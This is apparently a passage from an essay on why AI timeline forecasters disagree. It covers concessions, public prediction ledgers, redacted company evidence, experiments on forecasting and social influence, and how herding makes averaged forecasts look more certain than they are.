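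Forecasters can also concede before a judge has to rule. An early concession saves years of argument about technicalities, and an explanation of what went wrong is more useful than the concession itself. Barnett listed his mistakes after losing his bets. Todd did much the same in October 2026, although critics of his original article had accused him of believing company hype, not of underestimating progress. Readers can check whether they made the same mistakes, which they couldn't have done if he had only announced a new date.

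Concessions may also persuade people more than benchmark scores do, since one of the strongest cruxes for both groups in the 2023 collaboration was a change of mind among their own peers. A well-known sceptic's concession could therefore move other sceptics more than another record on FrontierMath. But a person may concede because the evidence changed or because being in the minority was unpleasant, and others can't tell which unless the person gives reasons. Cowen and Hanson note that people who agree too easily often suffer more shame than people who hold out, so social pressure usually discourages conceding.

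### Ledgers and company data

A public ledger makes it harder to forget a failed prediction, but the choice of predictions can determine what readers conclude from it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had come due, with one hit and four misses.

| Record | Who chose the predictions | Who graded them | Result |
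|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The site, for loudness | The site, with two AI models as a check | 1 hit, 4 misses |
| State of AI Report, since 2018 | The forecasters | The forecasters | 33 hits, 13 partial, 23 misses |
| Todd's review | Todd, largely from surveys and his own article | Todd | Almost everyone too slow |

A reader of only the AI Forecast Ledger would conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, while a reader of only Todd would conclude that they underestimate it. Both conclusions can be right about their own samples, because predictions that get publicity tend to give early dates, while a survey asks everyone the same question, including people whose predictions would never have made headlines.

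The ledger also leaves out probabilities. Its only hit is the olympiad gold medal, credited to Yudkowsky as a prediction that an AI would win one by 2025. Yudkowsky had said the chance was at least 16%, so he may well have thought it unlikely. Grading forecasts this way would also count about four in five sensible warnings about 20% risks as failures. A fairer ledger would cover forecasters chosen beforehand, record everything they predict, and include the odds. Compiling it would take much more work than grading eleven famous quotations, and most public figures would not give odds.

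A ledger can't help when one side has evidence that the other can't see. This problem is getting worse because Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies. Outsiders can follow time horizons on a public chart, but they depend on the companies for the speedup figure. The METR report that did most to shorten timelines in November 2026 also had most of its strongest evidence redacted.

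Under Aumann's assumptions, the redactions would hardly matter, because METR's estimate would summarise the hidden evidence and everyone would move towards it. But a reader who doubts METR's judgment needs the evidence itself. A company worried about helping its competitors could still publish a few preselected figures at fixed intervals, so that it can't publish only when they look impressive. The leading companies could also ask their staff the same question about how much AI helps them, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not done yet. A shared survey would cost almost nothing and would show how much of the difference is real, though it would still rely on employees' own estimates, which may be too high at every company.

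### What experiments have found

Experiments on these practices have mostly covered subjects other than AI, with mixed results. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes proposed that people who put numbers on their beliefs and keep score become more moderate, both in their own politics and in the views they attribute to the other side (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, 2018). Chen reports that the three found less polarisation among tournament participants, though political moderation is not the same as agreement on a forecast.

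Chen then ran his own experiment with 518 members of the public. They forecast figures on climate, the economy and war, read forecasts and reasons that Chen had prepared for five imaginary teammates, and could then revise their answers. Chen randomly assigned people to read either similar or diverse views. The type of views made no significant difference to overall accuracy. People who read similar views changed their forecasts more often than people who read diverse ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to bring opponents together. We can infer little about weeks of serious argument from a short online survey, but the results don't support the idea that exposure to disagreement is enough to bring opponents together.

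The format of an exchange may matter more. In an experiment on judging whether news stories were true, *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* compared groups who saw each other's probabilities with groups who saw only yes-or-no answers. The odds that a person's judgment improved were almost eight times as high with probabilities, and people of every political leaning benefited. Part of that advantage probably comes from how improvement is counted, because a small shift in a probability is enough, while a yes-or-no answer has to be reversed. Still, the result supports stating probabilities instead of taking sides.

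Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork to test the effect on accuracy, not agreement. More accurate forecasters should give closer forecasts on questions that resolve soon. Nobody yet knows whether the same training would bring their AGI forecasts closer together, because they haven't received the feedback that would correct them.

The evidence on adversarial collaboration is more favorable, but it comes from people who had not abandoned a project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* contacted 87 people and heard from 29. They generally found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, the conflicts minor and the results better. One of them said that people don't change their minds much, and "just open them a little wider." If better understanding is the main benefit, there may be easier ways to get it.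 The podcast analysis in *Why They Disagree* produced much the same account of the disagreement as the eight-week collaboration, without taking up any of the disputants' time.

### Agreement without knowledge

A and B could converge by splitting the difference and both saying 35%, but nobody would learn anything. An onlooker who trusted them equally would already have been at 35%, and would now lose the information that two people had looked at the question and reached very different conclusions.

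Copying also makes a crowd look better informed than it is. If *n* forecasters each have a typical error of σ years, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If ten forecasters each have a typical error of ten years and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts will typically be off by about 3.2 years. If they have read and deferred to one another until their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will be off by about 9.1 years, which is hardly better than asking one of them. Their dates would also be less than half as spread out, so the group would look more certain.

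Psychologists have seen this happen with simpler questions. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn what others have guessed move towards the more common answers, and if the crowd was biased to begin with, they gather around a value that can be far from the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that studies have found both benefits and harm, and argues that the result depends on how the first guesses were distributed. Wide disagreement doesn't prevent herding, judging by the title of *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, and few subjects have a wider spread of opinion than AGI.

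Even ideal reasoners can agree on a bad answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that Aaronson's result guarantees that two such reasoners will nearly agree, but leaves open when their shared estimate will be close to correct. More discussion can also push groups apart. In the simulations in *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), agents who cared only about accuracy still polarised, partly because of how they judged their sources' reliability. Someone who finds short timelines absurd may trust METR less after it reports a doubling, while someone who expects short timelines may trust it more.

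Forecasters can publish both the date they reach by their own reasoning and the date they would act on after taking other people's opinions into account. That lets them benefit from those opinions without hiding their own. Barnett came close in 2022, when he gave his model's date separately from his final forecast. If everyone did this, readers could average the independent dates and see how much of any convergence came from new evidence. But someone who has spent years among other forecasters may no longer know what they would have concluded alone. Abram's dates depended on whom he had last talked to, and it isn't clear which of them, if any, he reached independently.
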